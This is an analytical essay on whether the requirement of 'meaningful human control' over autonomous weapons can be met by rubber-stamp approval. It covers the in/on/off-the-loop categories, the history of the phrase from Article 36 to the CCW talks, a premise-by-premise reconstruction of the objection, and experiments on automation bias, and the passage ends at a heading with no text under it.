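# The objection that "meaningful" human control of weapons can still be met by rubber-stamp approval

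## Human approval of weapons and the demand that control be "meaningful"

Campaigners, lawyers and a number of governments want to require meaningful human control of weapons that can choose their own targets. A person would have to control the use of force, and that control would have to be more than nominal. The phrase dates from 2013 and is now used routinely in diplomacy on autonomous weapons, although states have never agreed on what it means. Critics object that an army could formally meet the requirement by having someone approve every attack without really considering any of them.

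### Weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the definition in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition. The American one may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

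The American categories depend mainly on what the human operator does, which people in the field usually describe by the operator's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro traces the expression to human factors engineering. Asaro (2012), *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, lists six steps in the US Air Force's version of the cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

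A person is *in the loop* if each attack must wait for that person's approval. The Reaper drone works this way. In 2012 the British government told parliament that every use of the Reaper's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons law, reproduces the statement.

A person is *on the loop* if the weapon can attack on its own while the person watches and can veto. The usual example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles. A missile may arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each burst of fire, so the crew decides when to switch the gun on, supervises it, and switches it off if circumstances change. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre 2015), a primer by two American defense analysts, reports that at least 30 countries had similar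 supervised defensive systems.

A person is *off the loop* if they take no part after a weapon is activated. The SMArt 155 artillery shell works this way. The commander chooses the area it will search. Once fired, the shell uses sensors to look for something that fits a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match, according to Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013).

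The labels are imprecise. Under the American directive, a homing munition counts as "semi-autonomous" only if its users can make it likely that every target in the seeker's view is one an operator has already selected, so the same munition could change category depending on how a crew used it.

An operator can be in the loop while doing very little. The Department of Defense also classes a weapon as semi-autonomous when software finds, identifies and ranks the targets and prompts the operator, provided that the operator keeps the decision to select. The operator would be in the loop whether that decision took an hour or a second.

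### What the law asks of an attacker

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, matter for human control of weapons. Distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack require the attacker to take all feasible steps, including in the choice of weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.

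Proportionality is the hardest of these to hand to a machine or a hurried person. Article 36 argued that nobody can explain where the tipping point between harm and advantage lies, and that finding it takes moral judgement. Asaro makes the stronger claim that the law requires people to deliberate about the lives at stake rather than perform a calculation. If he is right, someone who approves an attack without thinking has failed in that duty even if the target is lawful. Some lawyers disagree. They hold that the test of a lawful attack is the same whether a soldier or an autonomous weapon carries it out, and that human control is useful mainly as a means of passing that test.

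### The button and the light bulb

The standard illustration of empty approval went through several versions. Asaro imagined someone with little training who watches targets come up one after another on a screen, and who has to confirm each one and press a button to authorise the attack. Without time to deliberate, or without the relevant information, such a person "may be no better than an automaton". In November 2013 Article 36 simplified this to someone who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. Horowitz and Scharre then gave the version used here, in which a person sits in a room under instruction to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and a weapon fires at each press. Their footnote credits Asaro, although his version has a screen instead of a light bulb.

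Suppose an engineer now removes the person and wires the bulb to the trigger. The weapon still fires at the same moments and hits the same things. In the original arrangement, a person fired every shot, and an investigator could truthfully record that, but no shot depended on anything the person believed or decided. A person controls a weapon only if their judgement can change what it does, so firing every shot did not give this person control.

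Horowitz and Scharre's example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range suggests that a person can act on a machine's cue and still be in control. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. There may be only seconds to decide, and a computer guides the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre count the pilot as in control because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation, and then judges whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. The example assumes that pilots do this, but whether they always do is a factual question. The pilot makes much the same hand movement as the person in the room, so someone who saw only the movement could not tell them apart.

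The versions also differ over what the human lacks. In Article 36's version, it is information. The person in Horowitz and Scharre's version also lacks information but is under instruction as well, which raises the separate question of whether he or she is free to refuse. Asaro lists time, training, information, accountability, and relief from extreme physical and emotional stress. An operator may have some of these but not others, such as an excellent picture of the target but only two seconds to look at it, or several hours but a commander who does not accept refusals. The term *rubber-stamp approval* covers all such cases, meaning a human approval given without the information, time or freedom to decide otherwise.

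The light bulb thought experiment is deliberately extreme, which limits how much it can prove, since real operators nearly always know something about what they are attacking. Asaro concludes only that including a human in the decision is necessary but not sufficient. The thought experiment does not show how much information or time would be enough.

### From a British policy paper to Geneva

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a reply to the British government. On 26 March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor, and had written that letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought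 this would be "entirely legal" if someone could show that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law.

Article 36 responded with *Killer Robots*, which it released on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Article 36, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013). The NGO welcomed the minister's pledge and took it to rule out fully autonomous weapons by implication. But it complained that the ministry's doctrine cast doubt on the pledge and that the government had not spelled out what human control meant. Humans would set at least some mission parameters for any fully autonomous weapon that anyone envisages, so in a thin sense such a weapon would be under human control too. Article 36 called this "clearly not sufficient" and asked the government to commit itself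 to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

In April 2013, the word "meaningful" was first meant to exclude someone remote from the attack, who sets the parameters, launches the weapon and has no more to do with it. Article 36 turned to the person who presses a button at every attack seven months later, in a memorandum for diplomats in Geneva, which observed that having a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop does not in itself ensure meaningful control. By March 2015, Article 36 (2015) was using the button to explain the word, writing that control must be meaningful in the sense that it must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

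Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, base the idea of meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who presses "fire" in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The rubber-stamp objection challenges how well the phrase "meaningful human control" rules out the second case.

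States party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, held an informal meeting of experts on 13–16 May 2014, the first time governments met to discuss autonomous weapons. (A formal Group of Governmental Experts, the GGE, later took over the work and began drafting text.) In its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014), the NGO Article 36 asked the diplomats for a new legal instrument containing a positive obligation of meaningful human control. In its briefing paper for the meeting, Article 36 (2014), it urged states to accept that control must be "meaningful not formulaic".

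Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* reported that "meaningful human control" had emerged as the main point of common ground. Christof Heyns, the UN expert who had called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons the year before, told the Arms Control Association that there had been "a lot of interest" in the concept and that it needed further development. But an American official said it was premature to consider where the discussions might lead.

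Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", because commanders have to make legal judgements about individual attacks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether the human was supposed to control the attack, the weapon system or only certain functions of it. The word "meaningful" was negotiable from the start. Article 36 listed "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as terms for the same or similar ideas, and Roff and Moyes treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needed a collective definition.

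This openness probably helped the phrase to spread, since a government could welcome it without finding out which of its own weapons would fail the test. Even British defence doctrine, the original target of the criticism, now refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. Several groups, including Article 36, have listed what the control should consist of. But in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, still found no clear and enforceable standard in the phrase.

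### The person left holding the blame

The worry is that empty approval is not only useless but also gives everyone else somebody to blame. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, a human who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. The name refers to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that here the human protects the technology. One of her cases in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which early headlines blamed on human error. The operators did make the accident worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room gave them no direct reading of a crucial water level, and managers had tolerated a recurring fault for weeks.

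Elish's cases are civilian, so they apply to weapons only by analogy, though the analogy is reasonable. Asaro thought people are less inclined to hold someone responsible for a decision made in a rush or without the facts, and that the blame should extend to whoever designed such a job. Elish's cases suggest that the nearest operator may be blamed anyway. An army that had to explain an unlawful strike would find it convenient to have a record showing that a named person approved the target. That record would look the same whether the person had studied the target or had only seen a light go on.

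A requirement for human control can be met by someone who only presses a button to approve each attack. The campaign group Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to rule out such approval. Horowitz and Scharre doubted in 2015 that the word could do this without a definition, writing that at best it "merely shifts the debate" to what is meaningful. An army that calls its approvals human today could call them meaningful tomorrow without changing how it makes them. It therefore remains open whether the word excludes rubber-stamp approval or only gives it a better name.

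## The objection, premise by premise

Critics who say that the word "meaningful" only moves the problem may be making any of three complaints. The first, vagueness, is that nobody can tell what the word requires. The second, regress, is that any definition of it will contain further words that need defining. The third, formal compliance, is that however the treaty defines the word, an army can meet the requirement on paper with approvals that nobody thought about. People tend to confuse these complaints because all three seem to end with an operator pressing a button. But they have different answers, and good answers to vagueness and regress barely address formal compliance.

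### Vagueness

Horowitz and Scharre wrote that the phrase at best shifts the debate to what is meaningful. They worried that governments would agree to meaningful human control without agreeing on what it was. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) shows how that could happen by imagining three states that all endorse it. State X thinks it requires informed human approval of each action a weapon might take. State Y thinks it is enough for an operator to watch and veto. State Z thinks the original programming already supplies the control, so nobody needs to do anything after launch.

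Some people have held views close to State Z's. Crootof cites a report by the political scientist Charli Carpenter from the 2014 meeting in Geneva, where an American delegate had implied that humans would of course control autonomous weapons, since humans program them. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) found that some people still think the phrase means a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who codes part of the targeting software and then leaves the weapon to make its own decisions in battle. He calls the word "too vague to be of any practical use".

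This would be a serious fault in a treaty, because X, Y and Z could all sign it and none could show that another had broken it. But a rubber stamp might still break the treaty, because a vague word can exclude some cases. A man of five feet is not tall, even though nobody knows at what height a man becomes tall. Crootof thinks "meaningful" works the same way. For her, a trained and informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does has meaningful control, while an untrained, uninformed person who pushes a button at every red light is "merely a human rubber stamp", and the difficult cases are the many in between. Even agreement on the two clear cases depends on nobody taking State Z's view that programming is enough, because on that view it hardly matters what the operator does.

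Roff and Moyes would answer that they used the word "meaningful" only to mark a concept that still needs defining, and they complain that diplomats "fixate" on it. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) more bluntly calls the phrase a "placeholder" and observes that any other adjective would leave the same question open. On this view, the word is expected to be vague while the parties are still negotiating what it means.

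That seems a fair account of what the campaigners were doing. They did not claim that the adjective settled anything. But somebody has to define "meaningful" before the parties sign, and the record on this is poor. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), Roff herself recalled that Moyes, who coined the phrase, had privately described it as a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table. She found that after ten years of debate the standard for meaningful control had become a set of "sliding goal posts", and that little clarity had resulted.

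States did not define "meaningful human control" in November 2026 either. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the CCW's review conference failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. The headline of Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Governments can keep using the phrase in their own doctrine, as Britain does. The placeholder reply explains why the phrase was undefined at first, but it does not justify a treaty that adopts the phrase while it is still undefined.

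### Regress

Horowitz and Scharre offered a definition with three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have sufficient information to ensure that their actions are lawful; and the weapon is properly designed and tested and its operators properly trained. Crootof predicted that even if states agreed on such a definition, they would argue over "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful".

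The primer gives her some support. Horowitz and Scharre say that adequate information should be enough for the person to make an informed decision about the lawfulness of the action. So "adequate" depends on "informed", and it is hard to say what "informed" means without saying how much information is adequate. Article 36 says in its 2017 paper that any description of meaningful control will probably consist of "further tests of sufficiency", and its own checklist for weapon reviewers uses such tests. Reviewers should consider whether the technology is sufficiently predictable, whether the commander can sufficiently constrain the area and duration of the attack, and whether the system leaves sufficient capacity to intervene. Article 36 admits that the checklist draws no clear line between enough control and too little.

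Official lists have the same trouble, since an item meant to explain the phrase can lead to a new dispute. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General reported what states thought meaningful human control should include, and one item was the ability of humans to exercise judgement "to the extent required by" international humanitarian law. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Zamani asked whether that means only the existing rules on targeting or also new rules specific to autonomous weapons.

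A regress of definitions is fatal only if nobody can use a word before defining every word in its definition. Courts regularly apply words without defining them so fully. They decide whether a driver took reasonable care by considering how fast the car was going and what the driver could see, without a definition of "reasonable" that would settle the next case in advance. As decisions accumulate, other drivers learn roughly what the law requires. The law of war also uses many such words, including "excessive" in the rule on proportionality and "feasible" in the rule on precautions. Crootof thinks some imprecision is an advantage in a rule about new weapons.

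Defining a term can also help even when the definition uses words that need defining themselves. An investigator can start checking whether an operator was "informed" by finding out what was on the screen, but "meaningful" control offers no such starting point. Horowitz and Scharre's definitions are also not completely circular, because they tie information to the purpose of judging whether the attack is lawful. An operator who had no idea whether civilians were nearby, and could not rely on a colleague's assessment of that, did not have enough information to judge proportionality, whatever "sufficient" means in harder cases.

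The comparison with the driver is imperfect, however, because an outsider, the judge, gives "reasonable" its meaning by applying it to evidence that the driver does not control. If every driver in an accident could certify his or her own care, the word would soon mean very little. A longer definition would not help much, because the same drivers would be applying it.

### Formal compliance

Several writers have stated parts of the objection that rubber-stamp approval can count as meaningful human control. Davidovic, a philosopher who works on military ethics, fears in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022) that armies will end up with "pretend human control", which would give only an appearance of safety, dignity or oversight. Holland Michel points out that someone can have all the infrastructure of control, such as a kill switch, without any duty to use it, and may never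 touch it. Neither sets the argument out in steps, but a reconstruction might run as follows.

1. The words "meaningful human control" do not settle whether a given approval counts, so somebody has to judge whether it does.
2. The army that wants to carry out the attack makes that judgement.
3. The army judges from records that look the same whether the operator considered the target or only pressed the button.
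4. Considered approval is slower and costs more than rubber-stamp approval, so armies under pressure drift towards rubber stamps.
5. Therefore an army can pass off rubber-stamp approval as meaningful control, and in time some armies will.

The "can" in the conclusion depends only on premises 1 to 3, while the "will" also depends on premise 4. Someone could accept that the loophole exists and still doubt that many armies would use it.

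A defender of the phrase might object that such an army has broken the requirement, not met it. That is true if Crootof is right about the clear cases, because an operator who only responds to a light does not have meaningful control, even with a certificate. But under premises 2 and 3, nobody outside the army can tell that it has broken the requirement, and the army itself may not know.

Premise 1 is a claim about wording, and Crootof and Holland Michel both make it in roughly these terms. It is the only premise that a better definition could weaken, and the other three are empirical.

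Premise 2 is part of the reconstruction. It describes a current arrangement that states could change. Even Article 36, which coined the phrase "meaningful human control", has relied on self-assessment. In a 2017 paper, it proposed relying heavily on national weapon reviews, in which a state examines its own new weapons before adopting them. Article 36 insisted that these reviews are not enough alone, and called for a treaty obligation to give reviewers a definite standard to test against. But the reviewers would still work for the state that wanted the weapon. They would also be assessing whether the weapon *allows* a commander enough control, so a weapon could pass review and then go to a unit where nobody exercised any.

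An army can also set its own standard through practice, without certifying anything. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examined 28 air defence systems and concluded that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more of their tasks. No government announced that this was acceptable, but militaries got used to it, and Bode and Watts argue that the habit became an "unspoken norm" about how small a role for the operator is appropriate. Horowitz and Scharre took nearly the opposite view of such weapons. They counted supervised defensive systems as examples of meaningful control, and argued that no practical definition could rule out weapons that are already used without controversy. They are probably right about what states will sign, but their approach also lets existing military practice influence what armies are required to do.

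Premise 2 is not true everywhere. In civilian life, courts have sometimes examined whether a human decision was only a token one, and nothing in principle prevents an outside body from doing the same for weapons. Such checks have so far received less attention than the search for a definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who describe the requirement as "little more than an empty box", propose detailed content for a treaty in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019). They call transparency and verification crucial to making it work, but say they cannot address them there in detail.

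Premise 3 is also part of the reconstruction, and the support for it is indirect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with human oversight of automated decisions in general, recommends that organisations require reviewers to document their reasons when they agree with the machine as well as when they disagree, and audit a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. This advice would be unnecessary if an ordinary list of approvals already showed which ones were considered. A better log could record how long the operator looked at a target, which images they opened and how often they refused. Even these records would need interpreting, since an operator who never refuses may be a rubber stamp or may have a machine that is nearly always right. But premise 3 is probably the easiest of the four to make false.

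Two papers support premise 4. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that approval of each decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput", that is, when there are too many decisions to get through. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI, suggests that time pressure and complexity may leave military oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice". Establishing how often this happens, and how badly, requires experiments and evidence from the field.

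Davidovic describes how approval can also become empty without pressure, haste or bad faith. Her main example is CODE, a project to let one person supervise a group of drones. On a search-and-destroy mission, a human exerts control by drawing the box in which the drones search, confirming the target and accepting the plan of attack. Developers rightly test such a system with trained operators in place. If the machine and the operators together are not accurate enough, the developers keep making changes, often to the display or the training, until the operators reliably reach the right outcome.

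Davidovic then imagines a targeting system that is better than people at recognising lawful targets. During tests, the staff distrust it whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but is not one, so the developers remove the confusing information from the display. The staff then accept the system's answer, and they are right to do so. Davidovic doubts that what they still have counts as meaningful control.

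This is a thought experiment, and she does not say that any particular program has done it. It also complicates the objection, because the approvals in her example have become more accurate. An army could honestly report that its operators were making fewer mistakes, but it would have lost a check on the machine's mistakes. If the object beside the target really is a school bus and the machine gets this wrong, the operator's screen may no longer show the information that would have made them hesitate.

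One can also accept the whole argument and deny that it matters much. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats human control as a series of judgements by designers, commanders and operators, and suggests that in some ways the operator has the least control. A commander who confines a weapon to a small area for an hour may do more to protect civilians than an operator who approves each shot. Roff likewise insists that meaningful human control was always about processes and rules, never about a person physically controlling the weapon. If they are right, rubber-stamp approval at the last step might do little harm.

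But then the operator's approval should not count as evidence of control either. An army that relies on its commander's judgement would have to show that the commander exercised it. Commanders can also sign forms without exercising judgement, and a process can exist only on paper. The Just Security essay concludes that states should have to specify who exercises judgement, and where and when. An investigator would then at least know whose work to examine.

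### Vague rules and easily gamed rules

A more precise requirement is often no harder to satisfy in form only, although much of the debate assumes it is. A rule is precise if people can agree about what it covers, but an army can still game a precise rule if it can meet the wording without doing what the rule was for.

Suppose a treaty required operators to wait at least 30 seconds before approving an attack. The rule is precise enough that two enemies with the same log would agree on whether an operator had obeyed it. The drafters would want operators to spend that time thinking about the attack, but an operator could comply by looking out of the window for 30 seconds and then pressing the button. The rule would still limit each operator to 120 approvals an hour and remove the excuse that there was no time to think, although a commander who wanted more attacks could add more operators. Precision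 can even make matters worse, because an army then knows the minimum it must do to comply.

A vague rule can still be enforced. Holland Michel would prefer control to be "mindful", which is hardly more exact than "meaningful", but he suggests how investigators could use the word after an incident to judge the operator against a reasonable standard. They would ask whether the operator was attentive, and whether he or she trusted the machine uncritically or dismissed it blindly. An operator cannot meet that standard by letting a clock run down, and cannot know in advance what minimum will be enough. An army that expected such an investigation would have some reason to give its operators time and information. This depends on the investigators being independent and able to find out what happened, because an army that investigates itself could game "mindful" as easily as "meaningful".

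Some precise rules are hard to game. If a treaty bans a type of weapon outright, an army that complies has none, which is what the treaty was meant to achieve. Human control is much harder to regulate because what matters is a person's thinking, and any rule has to rely on something else that an outsider can observe.

For this reason, even a definition that removed the vagueness and stopped the regress could still allow purely formal compliance. Roff and Moyes made a similar point about existing law, warning that requiring only legal compliance is not enough when the key terms are so open that claims of human legal judgement could be "hollow". They gave this as a reason to require meaningful human control as well. The same warning applies to the word "meaningful" as long as the army using the weapon is the one interpreting it.

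### The least-effort test

One way to test whether a proposed requirement is easy to game is to ask what is the least a military could do and still meet the wording. Tax officials have to ask a similar question about a new tax, since some people will look for the least they can legally pay.

The test uses an imaginary army that does not want to spend any time or money on human control but does not lie. It excludes forged logs because they would defeat any wording, and catching them is a job for inspectors. The army adopts whichever arrangement takes the least time and money while still meeting the wording, including anything the text says about who checks and what they may see. The requirement allows a rubber stamp if, under that arrangement, nothing an operator or commander believed or decided could change what the weapon does.

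A rule that a person must approve every attack fails because the army can comply by putting someone in a room to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. The bare phrase "meaningful human control" was supposed to improve on that rule, but at its weakest it requires less. With no definition and no outside judge, the army can adopt State Z's reading, say that its programmers have already supplied the control, and do without the person in the room. The bare phrase omits Article 36's original words "over individual attacks", which would have made that reading harder.

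The Secretary-General's list is more detailed, and the test reveals a different weakness in it. According to the Lieber Institute, the list has six elements. One is that humans retain sufficient information. The other five are the abilities to exercise judgement, to limit the types of task and target, to restrict the duration, area and scale of use, to change the mission, and to interrupt or deactivate the system. Our reluctant army could provide all of these. It could install the switch, display a data sheet and authorise the operator to change the mission, then send through so many targets that the operator never did any of these things. An outside judge might object that nobody has an ability they have no time to use, but the army would answer that the operator could have stopped the system at any moment.

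Small changes in a rule's wording can make a large difference to how much checking it requires. Holland Michel suggests that an interface might make the user cross-check, through other sources, that no civilians are near a target before it will accept an approval. If the operator only has to confirm having checked, ticking a box is enough. If the interface stays locked until the operator opens a second source, the operator can open it without looking. But if the operator has to report something that only the second source shows, somebody has to look. That still does not prove that the operator would have refused a bad target, but it does rule out the case of an operator who approves whenever a light bulb comes on.

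The test is built around a worst case, and most armies will not behave that way. Horowitz and Scharre note that militaries generally have no interest in weapons they cannot control, although the desire for an advantage could push some towards such weapons anyway. Holland Michel grants that the norms now under discussion would require some deliberation from anyone who applied them in good faith. A requirement may therefore do some good even if it fails the test. Passing the test also does not make a rule good. A ban on Phalanx would pass easily, but it would deprive warships of a defence against missiles.

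## Evidence that human approval becomes routine

The evidence that pressure turns careful approval into rubber-stamping is more mixed than people debating autonomous weapons usually suggest. In some experiments, people abandon correct judgements because a machine disagrees with them, but soldiers and cadets have mostly been harder to sway. The best-known account from a real war, which the army involved disputes, describes reviewers who spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing.

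*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite having good reason to follow it. Automation bias is one explanation for why Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of aversion. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this. Only automation bias supports the objection, because a crew that overrules its machine is exercising judgement, even if it judges badly.

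### Advice that people cannot check

The most alarming results come from a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, and participants answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said at the start that it could be wrong, but nobody told participants that its advice was random.

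When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time in a laboratory version with 135 people and 67.3% of the time in an online version with 423. The advice was worthless, so following it made them less accurate. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1% on first answers to 53.8% in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

These numbers are high for a decision about killing people, but participants had little else to go on. The symbol had vanished, and they never learned whether their earlier answers had been right. Their average confidence in a first answer was only about 55%, so they had some reason to accept a second opinion. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident at first (66%) than those who changed it (49%). Participants were also less willing to change an answer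 from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they were not simply obeying the robot.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military target identification, and they did not set out to recruit soldiers. But a reviewer who sees a machine's verdict and none of the evidence behind it is in much the same position as their participants. The experiment suggests that such a reviewer would often defer to the machine even after forming an opinion, and would presumably defer more often without one.

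### Advice that people can check

People defer much less when they can see the answer for themselves. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, a teammate described as either an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

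Respondents switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that when the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. They think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. But the rise is only five percentage points, and switching is not the same as automation bias, because much of the advice was correct and people were right to take it.

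The follow-up study measured responses to good and bad advice separately. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

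Those percentages understate how common the bias was, because they seem to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues considered only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The rates would be higher still if they covered only people who had first given the right answer. The cadets' training may explain why they were less than half as likely as the public to be misled, although the researchers say they cannot prove that.

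Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That figure is hard to take at face value, because if only about half the rounds contained correct advice, respondents must have rejected roughly nine in ten correct answers. The count probably includes people who had already identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer, which doesn't show aversion to the advice. The researchers concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer. The evidence that cadets resisted bad advice is therefore sounder than the evidence for the reported aversion to good advice.

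Comparing this with the drone experiment is risky because the tasks and samples differ so much. But the obvious explanation for the gap is that people looking at an aircraft could check the advice against the picture, while people trying to remember a vanished symbol had nothing to check it against. Skill also seems to have mattered. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round right switched their answers on AI advice less often (18%) than people who got none right (over 25%).

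### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

The strongest evidence against the objection comes from *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information.

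Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume, with little evidence, that people will defer to targeting software, and that they pay little attention to research on algorithm aversion. He also cautions that his own result comes from a single study with clear limitations.

He is right that scholars have often assumed what they should have tested. But his experiment compares trust in a machine with trust in a colleague, and the objection is about whether people check what they approve. Suppose that a soldier approves seven in ten strikes proposed by an analyst and six in ten proposed by software, without looking into any of them. The soldier is averse to the software but still hasn't reviewed any of the strikes. When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the study's abstract on his blog in *AI for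 Military Support* (2026), a reader asked whether the soldiers had behaved differently because they knew they were being watched, which a reviewer in a war may not be.

For the Australian experiment in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol. In each of 12 clips, lasting about 20 seconds, a stranger approached carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera, and the officer decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the officers chose correctly.

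The officers could see the stranger, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. Both facts would encourage them to rely on their own eyes. With only 81 participants, the estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The result is evidence against the idea that soldiers will believe anything they see on a screen, but we can infer little from it about a reviewer who has only the label.

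Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, also expressed distrust. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, but this is weak evidence that they didn't, since few people would describe their own decisions that way.

### What a twelve-minute test leaves out

The objection is about approvals that become empty over time, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to observe that. The West Point cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey. None of them reviewed targets through night shifts for weeks while a commander asked for more. An operator who checks the first ten recommendations carefully may well stop checking by the thousandth, which a ten-round test could not detect.

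Several of the experiments also used unrealistically bad machines, since armies would not keep a targeting system that was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If this holds for targeting, operators will check a good system less than a poor one and will miss the good system's rare mistakes. The experiments with poor advice may therefore underestimate the problem.

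Software can also increase the number of targets people have to review. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 in a day. The same staff would have about 1/180 as much time to review each of the AI system's targets. Even reviewers with no automation bias would have to approve most of them on trust or let a backlog build up.

An army could avoid this by hiring more reviewers or attacking fewer targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps instead used software called the Maven Smart System to match, with only 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The software, built on technology from Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps to identify targets. It may have removed drudgery and given the 20 more time to think,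 but it also left far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

### Twenty seconds per target

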